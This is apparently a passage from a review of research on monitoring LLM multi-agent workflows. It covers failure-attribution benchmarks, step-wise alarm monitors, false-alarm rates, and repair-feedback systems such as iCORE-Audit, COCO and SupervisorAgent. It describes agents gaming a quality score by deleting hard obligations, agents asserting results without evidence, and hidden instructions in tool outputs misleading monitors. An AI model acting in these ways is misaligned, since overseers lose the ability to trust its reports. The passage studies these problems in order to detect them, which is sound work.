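Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead look for the step after which the run can no longer succeed. For the school, that is step 10, because the review agent could have caught the mistake until then. They replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and found such a step in only 66 (11.1%). In the rest, the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal, so no single action had made success impossible. The share ranged from 0% to 87.4% across agents and tasks.

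A model can look for errors after a run has failed or while the run is under way:

| | Diagnosis after failure | Continue-or-alarm verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The whole transcript | Only the steps so far |
| What it knows about the outcome | The run failed | Nothing |
| Number of verdicts | One | One after every step, until an alarm |
| Runs it must handle | Failed runs | Failed and sound runs |

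A monitor has to give continue-or-alarm verdicts, but most of the research concerns diagnosis after failure.

### Who&When, from 2025 to now

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from transcripts of 184 failed runs. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of these runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, which the group then settled by discussion.

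The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the transcript to the half it judged to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent responsible for the error, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best for identifying the step where it occurred, with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest transcripts, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

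Results have since improved a great deal. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best current result. The table gives the share of decisive steps that judges found without knowing the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a random step | 19.1% | 4.2% |
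| Always naming the first step (left) or the last step (right) | 15.9% | 12% |
| Best of the three GPT-4o methods, 2025 | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole transcript, 2026 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence graph, 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

In the influence-graph method, one agent divides the transcript into actions and links two actions when the later one carried over an error from the earlier one. A second agent starts from a suspicious action and follows these links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm the link in the original transcript. In the school's case, it might start from the wrong sum in the report and trace it back through the review to the coding agent's message.

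The method's lead over earlier methods is small. On the algorithm-built teams, it found 69 of 125 decisive steps, while the previous best found about 65 of 126. On Magentic-One, it only matched two earlier methods that used older models. Bakish and colleagues also report that it came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the algorithm-built cases, but this means little because those runs have at most 10 steps.

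The layout of the transcript mattered more for weaker models. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on the algorithm-built teams from 20.6% to 48.4%, but raised Opus 5's only from 46.4% to 48.8%.

Identifying the agent that made an error is much easier than identifying the step where it occurred. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One cases but the right step in only 6.9%. A monitor that relied on such a judge would often identify the right agent but send it back to redo the wrong step.

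A method's accuracy should also be compared with that of simple rules that ignore the transcript's content. In three sets of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the error was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels usually marked the step where the agent gave up. No judge they tested did as well. But on Who&When, the best current methods clearly beat every rule of this kind.

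### TRAIL, and finding every error

*TRAIL* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model must find every error in a run's trace. It contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors in more than 20 categories. The traces come from a multi-agent research system and a single programming agent, and include both successful and failed runs.

The strictest score is the share of reported errors that match a labeled error in both location and category. The best model in the original 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports the best current results, 61.6% and 63.8% respectively. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each whole trace.

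Their system also uses GPT-5.4, but has it judge each model call and tool call separately. For example, it scores each tool call on how well the call served its purpose. The system also checks the whole run for faults such as repeated calls or departures from the plan. Because the model is the same, the improvement comes from how the system divides up the reading.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The score measures the share of reported errors that are real, so a cautious system could score well while missing many errors. A language model translated the system's findings into the benchmark's categories, whereas the other judges had to use those categories themselves. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their system examines completed traces, so the results do not show how well it would work during a run.

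### Can a judge tell that a run has failed?

In Who&When, the judge is told that each run failed, but a monitor has to determine whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on customer-service runs that ended without an error message. It labelled 99% of them as failures, and its stated probabilities ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.43, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.50).

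Success in that test depended on what the agent had changed in a database, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. The test used one medium-sized model and one prompt, but the researchers cite a study of similar tasks in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

Judges can do better when they have explicit criteria. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of model judges used written scoring guides to grade agents' behaviour. The panel agreed with human annotators on 81.0% of pass-or-fail decisions, about as often as two humans agreed with each other, although it tended to give higher scores than the humans did.

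### How AgentForesight learns to raise an alarm

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to give continue-or-alarm verdicts. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and collected 2,272 runs of multi-agent systems on mathematics, coding, and web or question-answering tasks. The agents used GPT-5.4-mini.

Each of the 1,158 sound runs had to have a correct final result and no invalid tool calls, and GPT-5.4 had to judge that every step served its stated goal. The last two requirements matter because a run can succeed even if one agent made a mistake that another repaired.

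The 1,114 failed runs came from two sources. For the first, the researchers inserted an error into a sound run, such as a slip in a calculation or a misread test result, and kept the run only if it then failed. They therefore knew where the error was. For the second, they used GPT-5.4 to locate the error in runs that had failed naturally. Five separate calls proposed candidate steps, and three more checked each candidate. At least two of the three had to agree that the step existed, contained a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest such step.

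The first training stage uses pairs of prompts that differ by one step. If the decisive error is in step 6, one prompt contains everything through step 5, and the correct verdict is "continue". The other also contains step 6, and the correct verdict is an alarm that names step 6 and the responsible agent. Training makes the correct verdict more likely relative to wrong verdicts that the original model produced. Since only step 6 differs, the model has to learn what in that step signals the error.

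The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt eight times, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. An answer scores 1 for correctly choosing to continue and −1 for confusing a sound stretch with a faulty one. A correct alarm scores up to 1, depending on whether it names the right agent and how close it is to the right step. The step part of the reward is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the labelled step and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Badly formatted answers receive a penalty.

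The main measure is exact-step F1, which combines the share of failed runs flagged at the right step with the share of alarms that are right. If E is the number of failed runs flagged at exactly the right step, F the number of failed runs and A the number of alarms:

exact-step F1 = 2E / (F + A)

The original Qwen model scored 21.1. The first stage alone raised this to 35.6, the second stage alone to 50.4, and both together to 66.4.

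### What the AgentForesight results show

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6, the highest of the five commercially hosted models in the comparison. AgentForesight raised at least one false alarm in 2.4% of sound runs, and DeepSeek did so in 43.2%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result on the test runs | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged at the right step | 97 of 163 | 88 of 163 |
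| Failed runs flagged at the wrong step | 28 of 163 | 54 of 163 |
| Failed runs never flagged | 38 of 163 | 21 of 163 |
| Sound runs flagged | 4 of 169 | 73 of 169 |

AgentForesight's main advantage over DeepSeek is that it rarely raises alarms on sound runs. DeepSeek flagged more of the failed runs, and AgentForesight found the right step in only nine more runs than DeepSeek did. The published formula for precision leaves out alarms on sound runs, but the reported scores match the data only if those alarms are counted. Without them, AgentForesight would score about 67 and DeepSeek about 58, so false alarms on sound runs account for roughly half of AgentForesight's 20-point lead.

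A low false-alarm rate is valuable when failures are rare. About half of the test runs failed. If only 5% had failed and the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about 63% of AgentForesight's alarms would have come from failed runs, compared with 10% of DeepSeek's.

AgentForesight's lead over DeepSeek depends heavily on inserted errors. All the coding failures and 333 of the 397 mathematics failures contained one, and AgentForesight led by 27 to 30 points on those tasks. On web and question-answering tasks, where most failures were natural, it led by only 7 points (48.7 to 41.8). AgentForesight had trained on the same kinds of inserted error that appeared in the test, while DeepSeek had received only instructions. Inserted errors are common in this field because their labels are certain. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), consists of 12,326 runs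 with inserted errors.

The labels for natural failures are less certain because they rest on GPT-5.4's judgement. In one run, an agent answered "Yes" to a factual question in step 1 without looking anything up, then repeated the answer in step 2. The label puts the decisive error at step 2, but AgentForesight flagged step 1, which fits the definition of a decisive error better. Of the 28 AgentForesight alarms that did not match the labelled step, 21 were off by one step, so exact matching may understate how useful the alarms are.

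The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of 2026. The other four hosted models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label the data but did not test it as a monitor. Claude Opus 5 did much better than GPT-4o on Who&When, so a current frontier model could well narrow the gap.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested AgentForesight on Who&When, whose runs were not in its training data. They report that it named the right step in 57.7% of cases and the right agent in 73.1%, compared with 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are hard to compare because they seem to cover a different number of runs for each model. AgentForesight's step score fits 15 correct answers in 26 runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 37.2% fits 16 in 43. The researchers may have left out runs in which a model raised no alarm, though they do not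 say so. If both models were tested on the same 43 runs, AgentForesight's 15 correct answers would be 34.9%, slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so it cannot show whether the low false alarm rate holds for other systems.

All these tests used recorded runs, so they measure whether an alarm comes at the right place but not whether acting on it would have prevented the run from failing.

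### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that gives a verdict after every step has many chances to be wrong. If each verdict on a sound run has an independent probability p of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The runs in the AgentForesight data averaged 11.5 steps. At that length, a false alarm rate of 2.4% per run corresponds to about 0.21% per step, and 43.2% corresponds to about 4.8%. Real runs can be much longer. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of failures in long runs, the median length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps, depending on the source of the runs.

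| Steps in a sound run | Chance of a false alarm at 0.21% per step | At 4.8% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 2.4% | 43% |
| 51 | 10% | 92% |
| 257.5 | 42% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 250 steps, a monitor could raise a false alarm at only about one step in 4,900.

The true figures could be lower, because neighbouring verdicts are based on almost the same text and their errors probably cluster. They could also be higher if the model judges long transcripts less accurately. A designer can reduce false alarms by asking for fewer verdicts. With 20 checks in a long run, each placed just before an action that is hard to undo, the rate of 0.21% gives a 4% chance of at least one false alarm. However, with fewer checks, some errors go unnoticed for longer.

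Mistakes that agents later correct can cause false alarms. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came from mathematics runs in which a checking agent marked a correct answer as wrong but soon corrected itself.

### What each kind of check can catch

A model reading the transcript can notice errors of meaning that nobody anticipated. In one run from the AgentForesight data, the question was where a hotel was located, and the search agent returned the hotel's name. A rule requiring a source for every answer would have accepted this, because the source was genuine. A rule-based state check works better when the fault is in a recorded fact or when something is missing.

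| Fault | Transcript reader | Rule-based state check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answers a different question | Can compare the answer with the request | Misses it unless designers wrote a rule for it |
| The school's £800 price excludes a screen | Can notice if the supplier's description is in the transcript | Accepts the documented price |
| A plan uses version 3 of a requirement that is now at version 4 | Misses it if the transcript omits the versions | Compares the version numbers |
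| An agent ends politely without making the required change | May mistake the ending for success | Checks the database |
| Nobody has started a required piece of work | May overlook it in a long transcript | Finds it in the list of obligations |

A state check also returns the same result every time it runs on the same record. Instructions hidden in web pages and tool outputs can mislead a model that reads them, and Shah and Kathrotia give this as a reason to prefer fixed checks where possible.

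They also describe a way to combine the two, in which a model extracts specific facts from the text and a fixed rule makes the decision. For the school, the model would read the supplier's description and record whether the price includes a screen. Ordinary code would then compare that entry with the order and keep the total open if they did not match. The model could still misread the description, but a person could check the single fact it recorded.

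## How should a monitor return feedback, and how is the repair checked?

Detecting a fault helps only if an agent then corrects it without creating another. iCORE-Audit, the procedure Zhang and colleagues built on the iCORE record, therefore audits repairs as well as ordinary steps. It is added to an existing workflow, where the host software still assigns tasks to agents and iCORE-Audit checks the results.

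### The iCORE-Audit loop

Each iteration runs in this order:

1. **Check for an ending.** The procedure reports acceptance or rejection if the record meets the conditions for either.
2. **Request a step.** If a productive step is available, the host software picks an agent and gives it the part of the record that the step needs. The agent returns an output and any certificates that support it.
3. **Label the effects.** The procedure works out what the step would change in the cooperation graph, the obligation graph and the audit map, and builds a provisional state with those changes.
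4. **Audit the step.** If the provisional state breaks no rule, the system commits it. Otherwise, the system records the attempt and the violations but leaves the unsupported changes out of the obligation graph.
5. **Test the triggers.** The procedure recalculates soundness, stability and quality, then tests five conditions. If none holds, the next iteration begins.
6. **Send a diagnosis.** The diagnosis goes to the agent with authority to repair the fault, and that agent proposes a repair.
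7. **Audit the repair.** The system commits a repair that passes. If the repair fails, the system records the attempt and the feedback.

The run also ends if it reaches a fixed number of iterations. Any one of the five triggers is enough to start an intervention:

| Trigger | Example from the school's run |
|---|---|
| No productive step is available | The search agent has no other supplier to try, and all other work depends on the prices |
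| The run reaches the patience threshold | Three failed queries in a row, if the threshold is 3 |
| A hard flag, meaning a defect that requires repair | The coding agent tries to close the total without evidence |
| A beneficial reassignment exists | The coding agent would be better at the chart code by 0.40 |
| State quality is below a set threshold, τ | Quality is 0.875 and τ is 0.9 |

Hard flags also cover revoked evidence that other work relied on, and inconsistent results from the validator.

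In a system that enforces iCORE's rules, the quality threshold τ matters only when finished work went to the wrong agent. Soundness stays at 1 in such a system, so only poor assignments can lower quality, and poor assignments of unfinished work already trigger an intervention on their own. A poor assignment is hard to undo once the work is finished, so if τ is high, it could trigger an intervention after every later step, with nothing useful to repair.

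### What the diagnosis contains

A diagnosis has five parts. For the school's total, they would be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected obligations | Compute the total |
| Missing or invalid evidence | No price list, and no calculation that gives £18,400 |
| Current assignee | The coding agent |
| Feasible alternatives | The search agent and the review agent |
| Relevant history | The message with the total, and five queries that returned a login page |

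A bare warning that the run may fail contains none of this information. The coding agent would have to guess what was wrong, and might rewrite a correct part of the report or repeat the £18,400 figure more confidently.

Other systems also return specific evidence. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes one for data analysis. When an agent's step fails a check, the system sends the agent a description of the conflict, the observations behind it and hints for revision. If a database query runs but returns no rows, the system inspects the query's values and keys and reports what it finds. The agent then decides whether to revise the query, because an empty result can be correct.

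Designers also have to decide how much of the solution the monitor should supply. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that adds a short correction to a tool's result before the agent reads it. The correction gives a direction for the repair but not a complete solution. The monitor intervenes only when it has explicit evidence, such as a loop or an unexpected destructive action. The software in iCORE's trials recommended a specific action. A specific recommendation is easier for a weak agent to follow, but it makes the repair depend more on the monitor being right.

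iCORE-Audit chooses the recipient by a fixed rule. A diagnosis of missing evidence goes to the agent that holds the work or the one that proposed the faulty step. A diagnosis of poor assignment goes to an agent that the designers have authorised to change assignments. For the chart code, this need not be the search agent, which currently holds the work. Zhang and colleagues call the recipient the "responsible" agent, but the word refers to its authority to make the repair and does not imply blame.

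### One repair, from trigger to commit

Suppose that the coding agent proposes to close the total at £18,400 before anyone has found the prices.

1. **Trigger.** The audit finds no price list and no calculation. The system marks the total as awaiting repair, adds one to the patience counter and raises a hard flag.
2. **Diagnosis.** The coding agent receives the five-part diagnosis above.
3. **Failed repair.** The agent runs 23 × £800 = £18,400 in a tool and attaches the output. It now has a calculation, but the £800 comes from the model's memory. The audit rejects the repair because there is still no price list, and the counter rises again.
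4. **Successful repair.** After a further diagnosis, the agent proposes to mark the total as blocked until the search agent delivers a price list. The record shows that the total depends on the prices and that the search is unfinished, so this claim has valid evidence. The repair also withdraws the unsupported claim that raised the flag.
5. **Commit.** The system changes the total's status to "blocked". The counter resets only if the designers' progress test counts this change.

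The school still has no total. The repair corrected the record, so the review agent will not rely on a guess, but the search remains stuck and needs a separate intervention. Once a price list arrives, the coding agent can calculate the total as an ordinary step.

### The frozen comparison set

State quality is an average over the obligations under evaluation, so a workflow could raise its score by deleting the difficult ones. In the school's run, with the total awaiting repair, soundness is 1 and stability is 0.75, which gives a quality of 0.875. Only the poor assignment of the chart code lowers the score. If an agent deleted that obligation, the other three would score 1, but the report would have no chart.

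iCORE-Audit prevents this by fixing a comparison set before it sends the diagnosis. The set contains the affected obligations, any others that the repair might change, and the work that supports them. Their weights are fixed too. The system then calculates quality on this set before and after the proposed repair, and rejects the repair if the score falls.

A repair can legitimately change an obligation, so the system tracks each one through recorded links that show whether it stayed the same, was split into smaller parts, was replaced or was settled. An obligation counts as sound if the record contains the evidence for that change. If it disappears without such a record, it stays in the calculation and counts as unsound.

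The table applies the rule to a comparison set that contains only the chart code.

| Proposed repair | Quality of the whole run | Quality on the frozen set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.875 | 0.5 | |
| Give the chart code to the coding agent | 1 | 1 | Commit |
| Delete the obligation without evidence | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| Drop the chart, with a message from the school cancelling it | 1 | At least 0.5 | Commit |

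The rule compares averages, so a repair could correct one assignment and spoil another of equal weight without lowering the score. The published definitions also differ on what belongs in the set. In the main text, the set includes everything the repair "may" change, while in an appendix it includes what the proposed repair does change, which nobody can know until the agent proposes it. A working system would have to freeze every obligation that the agent could alter, or limit the repair to obligations already in the set.

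### Why quality never falls after an intervention

Zhang and colleagues prove that a committed repair never lowers quality on the frozen set. The proof is short because the audit accepts a repair only if it doesn't lower that quality, and committing the repair doesn't change the content the score is based on.

In trials by Zhang and colleagues, none of the 620 recorded interventions lowered quality on the frozen set, because the software replaced any proposed repair that would have lowered the score with an instruction to wait. They describe the result as enforced. It confirms that the software applied this rule, but it is not evidence that the feedback helped. Even if an agent had responded to every diagnosis with nonsense, no intervention would have lowered the score.

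The guarantee is also weak when evidence is missing. When the coding agent's unsupported total triggers the intervention, the system has already kept the false claim out of the obligation graph, so soundness is 1 both before and after the repair. The score cannot show whether the agent then did the calculation or merely marked the work as blocked. To find out whether feedback helps, researchers have to compare whole runs with and without it.

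### What would show that a repair worked

A run that succeeds after a repair might have succeeded anyway, because language models often give a different answer on a second attempt. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) controls for this by continuing each flagged run from the same checkpoint with different kinds of repair and with a plain retry that gives the agent no new information. The plain retry rescued 16% of the runs, so the researchers counted only the improvement over that rate as the effect of a repair.

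Retrying did not fix some faults. If a tool was broken, a new attempt returned the same broken result. The monitor could still save steps by ending the run early. In five looping runs, it stopped the agent after 10 steps each time, compared with 30 without this safeguard. Retrying probably won't fix the school's search either, since no diagnosis will get the agent past the login page without a password.

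A repair can remove the original fault without advancing the work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study that counted an agent as recovered only if the misbehaviour did not return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. A language model judged both conditions, so the measure depends on that model's reliability. The survey also describes a repair loop in which one agent fixes code and another reviews it, up to three times. If the reviewer rejects the third version, the loop returns that version anyway. iCORE-Audit would record the rejected version but not commit it.

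### COCO: roll back and regenerate

iCORE-Audit checks each step before committing its effects, so the workflow has to wait for the audit. COCO (Cognitive Operating System with Continuous Oversight), which Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, designed to avoid this delay, checks an agent's output while the next agents are already working on it. It needs no list of obligations, because a language model reads the outputs and judges them.

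Developers choose which agents to monitor, or let an automated test identify the ones most likely to fail. Before a monitored agent starts, COCO saves a checkpoint with the agent's instructions and the state of the workflow. After the agent finishes, a separate process sends the output and checkpoint to the monitoring model, which returns a report with:

- a verdict on whether the output contains an error;
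- its confidence in that verdict;
- the type of error (logic, format, content or systematic);
- an explanation;
- constraints for the correction.

If the model reports an error with confidence above a set threshold, COCO returns the workflow to the checkpoint and adds the explanation, the constraints and the failed output to the agent's instructions. The agent reasons through this feedback step by step and produces a new output, a process Liang and colleagues call reflection. The later agents then start again from that output.

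The agent gets only one correction, which prevents an endless exchange between agent and monitor. But the published procedure accepts the new output without checking it, so in the school's case, COCO could replace an unsupported £18,400 with another unsupported figure.

Liang and colleagues tested COCO on difficult arithmetic (GSM-Hard), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), writing short Python programs (MBPP) and writing sentences that connect given concepts (CommonGen-Hard). A tool called AFlow built the workflows automatically. The scores are percentages.

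| Agents | Monitor | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | MBPP | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.0 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 | 74.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 80.8 | 58.5 |
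| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 63.6 |

COCO's headline improvement of 6.5% over the unmonitored Qwen workflow is a relative gain, equal to 4.5 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also report that COCO reached 95.1% of the score of a model about 30 times larger, but the same workflow without a monitor reached 89.3% of that score.

The paper recommends using different models for the agents and the monitor, on the theory that two models have different blind spots. The results offer little support for this. With Qwen agents, changing the monitor from Qwen to Llama raised the average by only 0.2 points. Llama agents did much better with a Qwen monitor than with a Llama one, but Qwen is also the stronger model. When Llama monitored itself, accuracy on GSM-Hard fell by 4.5 points.

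Liang and colleagues also removed parts of COCO and measured the average score on GSM-Hard and MBPP. The unmonitored workflow scored 64.5.

| Version of COCO | Average |
|---|---|
| Neither reflection nor step-by-step reasoning | 69.0 |
| Reflection only | 68.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 71.5 |
| Both | 72.2 |

Reflection alone slightly reduced accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the failed output in the longer instructions confused the model when it did not reason through the feedback. COCO kept more than half of its gain without reflection or step-by-step reasoning. Some of that remaining gain may come from making a second attempt, but the study did not include a plain retry for comparison.

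COCO's effect on running time depended on the monitor. On GSM-Hard, a task took 15.6 seconds without monitoring, 15.0 with the Llama monitor and 22.7 with the Qwen monitor. Running the monitor in parallel reduces waiting, but each check is still an extra model call. The study gives no counts of tokens, the words or parts of words by which providers usually charge.

The main drawback of checking in parallel is that later agents may act on an error before the monitor finds it. If the review agent had already emailed the report, returning to a checkpoint would not recall the email. The old branch of the workflow also keeps running after the restart, which wastes computation. Liang and colleagues warn that several simultaneous failures could overwhelm the correction process. They also warn that their theory assumes agents make errors independently, which is often false when agents share a model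 or a source.

### SupervisorAgent: filter first, then choose an intervention

COCO calls a model to check every output of the agents it monitors. SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built mainly to reduce cost, first applies a filter in ordinary code. The filter calls the supervising model only if one of these conditions holds:

- a helper agent has submitted its final report;
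- a tool or a piece of code has returned an error;
- the agent has made several identical tool calls in a row, or has reached a periodic check;
- a tool's output is longer than 3,000 characters.

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools, the limit was five identical calls and the periodic check came every eight steps. The supervising model sees the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of the latest step. When it reviews possible inefficiency, it also sees the actions of all the other agents. It then chooses among four interventions:

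| Intervention | Effect | When the model can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent continues unchanged | Possible inefficiency |
| Provide guidance | Adds a hint after the tool's output | Error or possible inefficiency |
| Correct the observation | Replaces the tool's output with a corrected or shorter version | Error, long output or final report |
| Run a verification | Sends a question to another agent with its own tools and adds the answer | Error |

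The supervisor is instructed to compare the resources needed to let a repetitive agent finish with those needed to make it start again. For example, an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should usually continue.

In the school's run, the fifth identical query would trigger a review, and the supervisor might suggest another supplier. The supervisor would probably miss the unsupported total, because a short message without an error triggers a review only if it coincides with a periodic check.

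Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagents, an open-source agent framework. They used GPT-4.1 for GAIA and Qwen3-32B for the other benchmarks. The token counts include the tokens used by the supervisor.

| Benchmark | Score without | Score with | Tokens without | Tokens with | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 50.9% | 50.9% | 528,000 | 371,000 | −30% |
| GSM-Hard | 74.3% | 75.5% | 11,600 | 10,600 | −9% |
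| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 30.0% | 36.7% | 59,100 | 48,000 | −19% |
| HumanEval, programming | 92.1% | 92.7% | 40,900 | 31,200 | −24% |
| MBPP | 85.7% | 84.4% | 111,100 | 103,700 | −7% |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 81.1% | 79.8% | 12,000 | 11,300 | −6% |

Supervision consistently saves tokens, but the evidence that it improves answers is weak. On AIME, the gain was two problems out of 30. On GAIA, the supervised system solved two more of the hardest questions and two fewer of the medium ones.

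Much of the saving came from shortening long outputs, which has little to do with finding faults. Without shortening, the saving on GAIA fell from 30% to 16%. Shortening was also the main cause of delay. The full system took 321 seconds per task, compared with 234 without supervision and 236 with supervision but no shortening. Out of 165 answers, five fewer were correct without error correction and four fewer without guidance, differences that could be partly chance.

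The token saving also depends on the supervised system. Smolagents uses many tokens on GAIA, whereas another framework, AWorld, scored 60.0% with 128,000 tokens per task. On a set of 30 token-heavy tasks, adding SupervisorAgent to AWorld increased token use by 45% and raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 11. With its own checking agent instead, AWorld used even more tokens and answered 9 correctly.

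In one example, agents were asked about a story on the website of a company that makes dog harnesses. The unsupervised agents paged through a different company's site and found nothing. The supervised agent was also paging through a blog when the supervisor told it to search by date instead, and it found the story. Because the agents were searching different sites, the hint cannot explain the whole difference in results.

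Lin and colleagues acknowledge that shortening an output can remove important details, especially when it is over 200,000 characters long. Even apparent clutter, such as a marker that a page continues, can help an agent decide what to do next. Replacing an output also changes the evidence that later agents see, so a workflow that needs an audit should keep the original output.

SupervisorAgent has no separate test of whether a repair worked. If an agent ignores a hint, the filter may flag the agent again, but the supervisor can give at most two hints per subtask. This cap limits the harm from a supervisor that keeps giving bad advice, but an agent can remain stuck after the second hint.

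## What have controlled and real-model trials of state-grounded feedback found?

Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same tasks with and without state-grounded feedback from iCORE-Audit. The audited runs finished with more of the required work correct, whether a small neural network or a small language model chose the agents' actions. But the tasks were artificial. The monitor also both named the defect and recommended a specific action, so the trials cannot show how much each kind of feedback helped.

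### Six small tasks and two kinds of agent

Each task had three agents and a limit on the number of rounds.

| Task | Obligations | What a correct run does | Round limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Coverage | Six independent items | Completes each item once, with valid evidence | 7 |
| Decompose and Solve | One aggregate result with four hidden parts | Splits the work, finds the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and combines them into 10 | 9 |
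| Compatible Merge | Three parts and a combined result | Merges 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 into 1.0 while all three still have valid evidence | 8 |
| Dependency Ladder | Four items in a chain | Completes each item only after the one before it | 8 |
| Repair Verification | Draft, check, repair and final result | Replaces evidence that has gone stale | 9 |
| Capability Assignment | Mathematics, search, coding and review | Gives each item to an agent that is good at it | 7 |

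In the controlled runs, a neural network with about 1,500 parameters scored each available action, and no language model took part. The network used twelve features, including whether the action's prerequisites were ready, whether the acting agent was the most capable, and whether the audit had recommended the action. The researchers trained it on 8,000 synthetic examples.

The real-model runs covered only Binary Coverage, Decompose and Solve, and Capability Assignment. The language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct chose the actions. It has half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The software gave it a numbered list of actions with the task values already filled in, and it replied with a number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model did not solve the underlying problems, and they describe these runs as a test of choosing among supplied candidates.

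### Injected faults and compared systems

The controlled runs had either no injected faults or one kind of fault. The real-model runs had either no injected faults or a mixture of faults at lower rates.

| Fault | What the software did | Probability, controlled runs | Probability, real-model mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Removed the evidence for a completed, merged, repaired or checked item | 0.65 | 0.36 |
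| Poor assignment | Redirected an assignment to the least capable agent | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Stall | Replaced an action with waiting | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Verifier delay | Made certificates available two rounds late | Every relevant certificate | Not used |

The researchers ran six systems on every combination of task and fault condition.

| System | What the monitor sees | Does it intervene? |
|---|---|---|
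| No monitor | Nothing | No |
| Interaction-only | The cooperation graph | Yes |
| Task-only | The obligation graph | Yes |
| Judge | The transcript | Yes |
| iCORE-Observe | The full iCORE state | No |
| iCORE-Audit | The full iCORE state | Yes |

The 540 controlled runs work out to three for each combination of six tasks, six systems and five conditions. The 108 real-model runs also work out to three per combination, across three tasks, six systems and two conditions.

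The controlled runs also replaced the language-model judge with a stand-in that picked the first suggested alternative with probability 0.70 and a random one otherwise. In the real-model runs, the judge was a language model with its own prompt, apparently the same half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither version shows how well a strong model would read the transcript.

### Detection scores, and why the full view is perfect

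The software measured detection on each proposed action before any monitor could change it, so iCORE-Audit's repairs could not make the test easier. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and penalise both missed defects and false alarms.

| View | Unsupported work, controlled | Unsupported work, real model | Poor assignment, controlled | Poor assignment, real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
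| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction-only | 0.810 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| Task-only | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Judge | 0.592 | 0.640 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Full iCORE state | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The full-view monitor's perfect score is largely due to how the trial defines a defect. An obligation counts as unsupported if the recorded state lacks valid evidence for a claim about it, and as poorly assigned if the declared values show a better agent. The monitor reads the same state and applies the same rules, so it can disagree with the answer key only if the software has a bug. No person labelled the faults independently. The scores therefore do not show how often iCORE would catch a mistake outside its rules, such as the school's £800 price for a computer without a screen.

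The partial views are more informative because they show which part of the record each diagnosis depends on, though the design also determines some of their results. The task-only monitor detected every poor assignment, and detecting one requires the agents' capability values. iCORE's formal definition places the evidence for those values in the cooperation graph, so the task-only view in the trials must have included the values separately.

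### What happened to the outcomes

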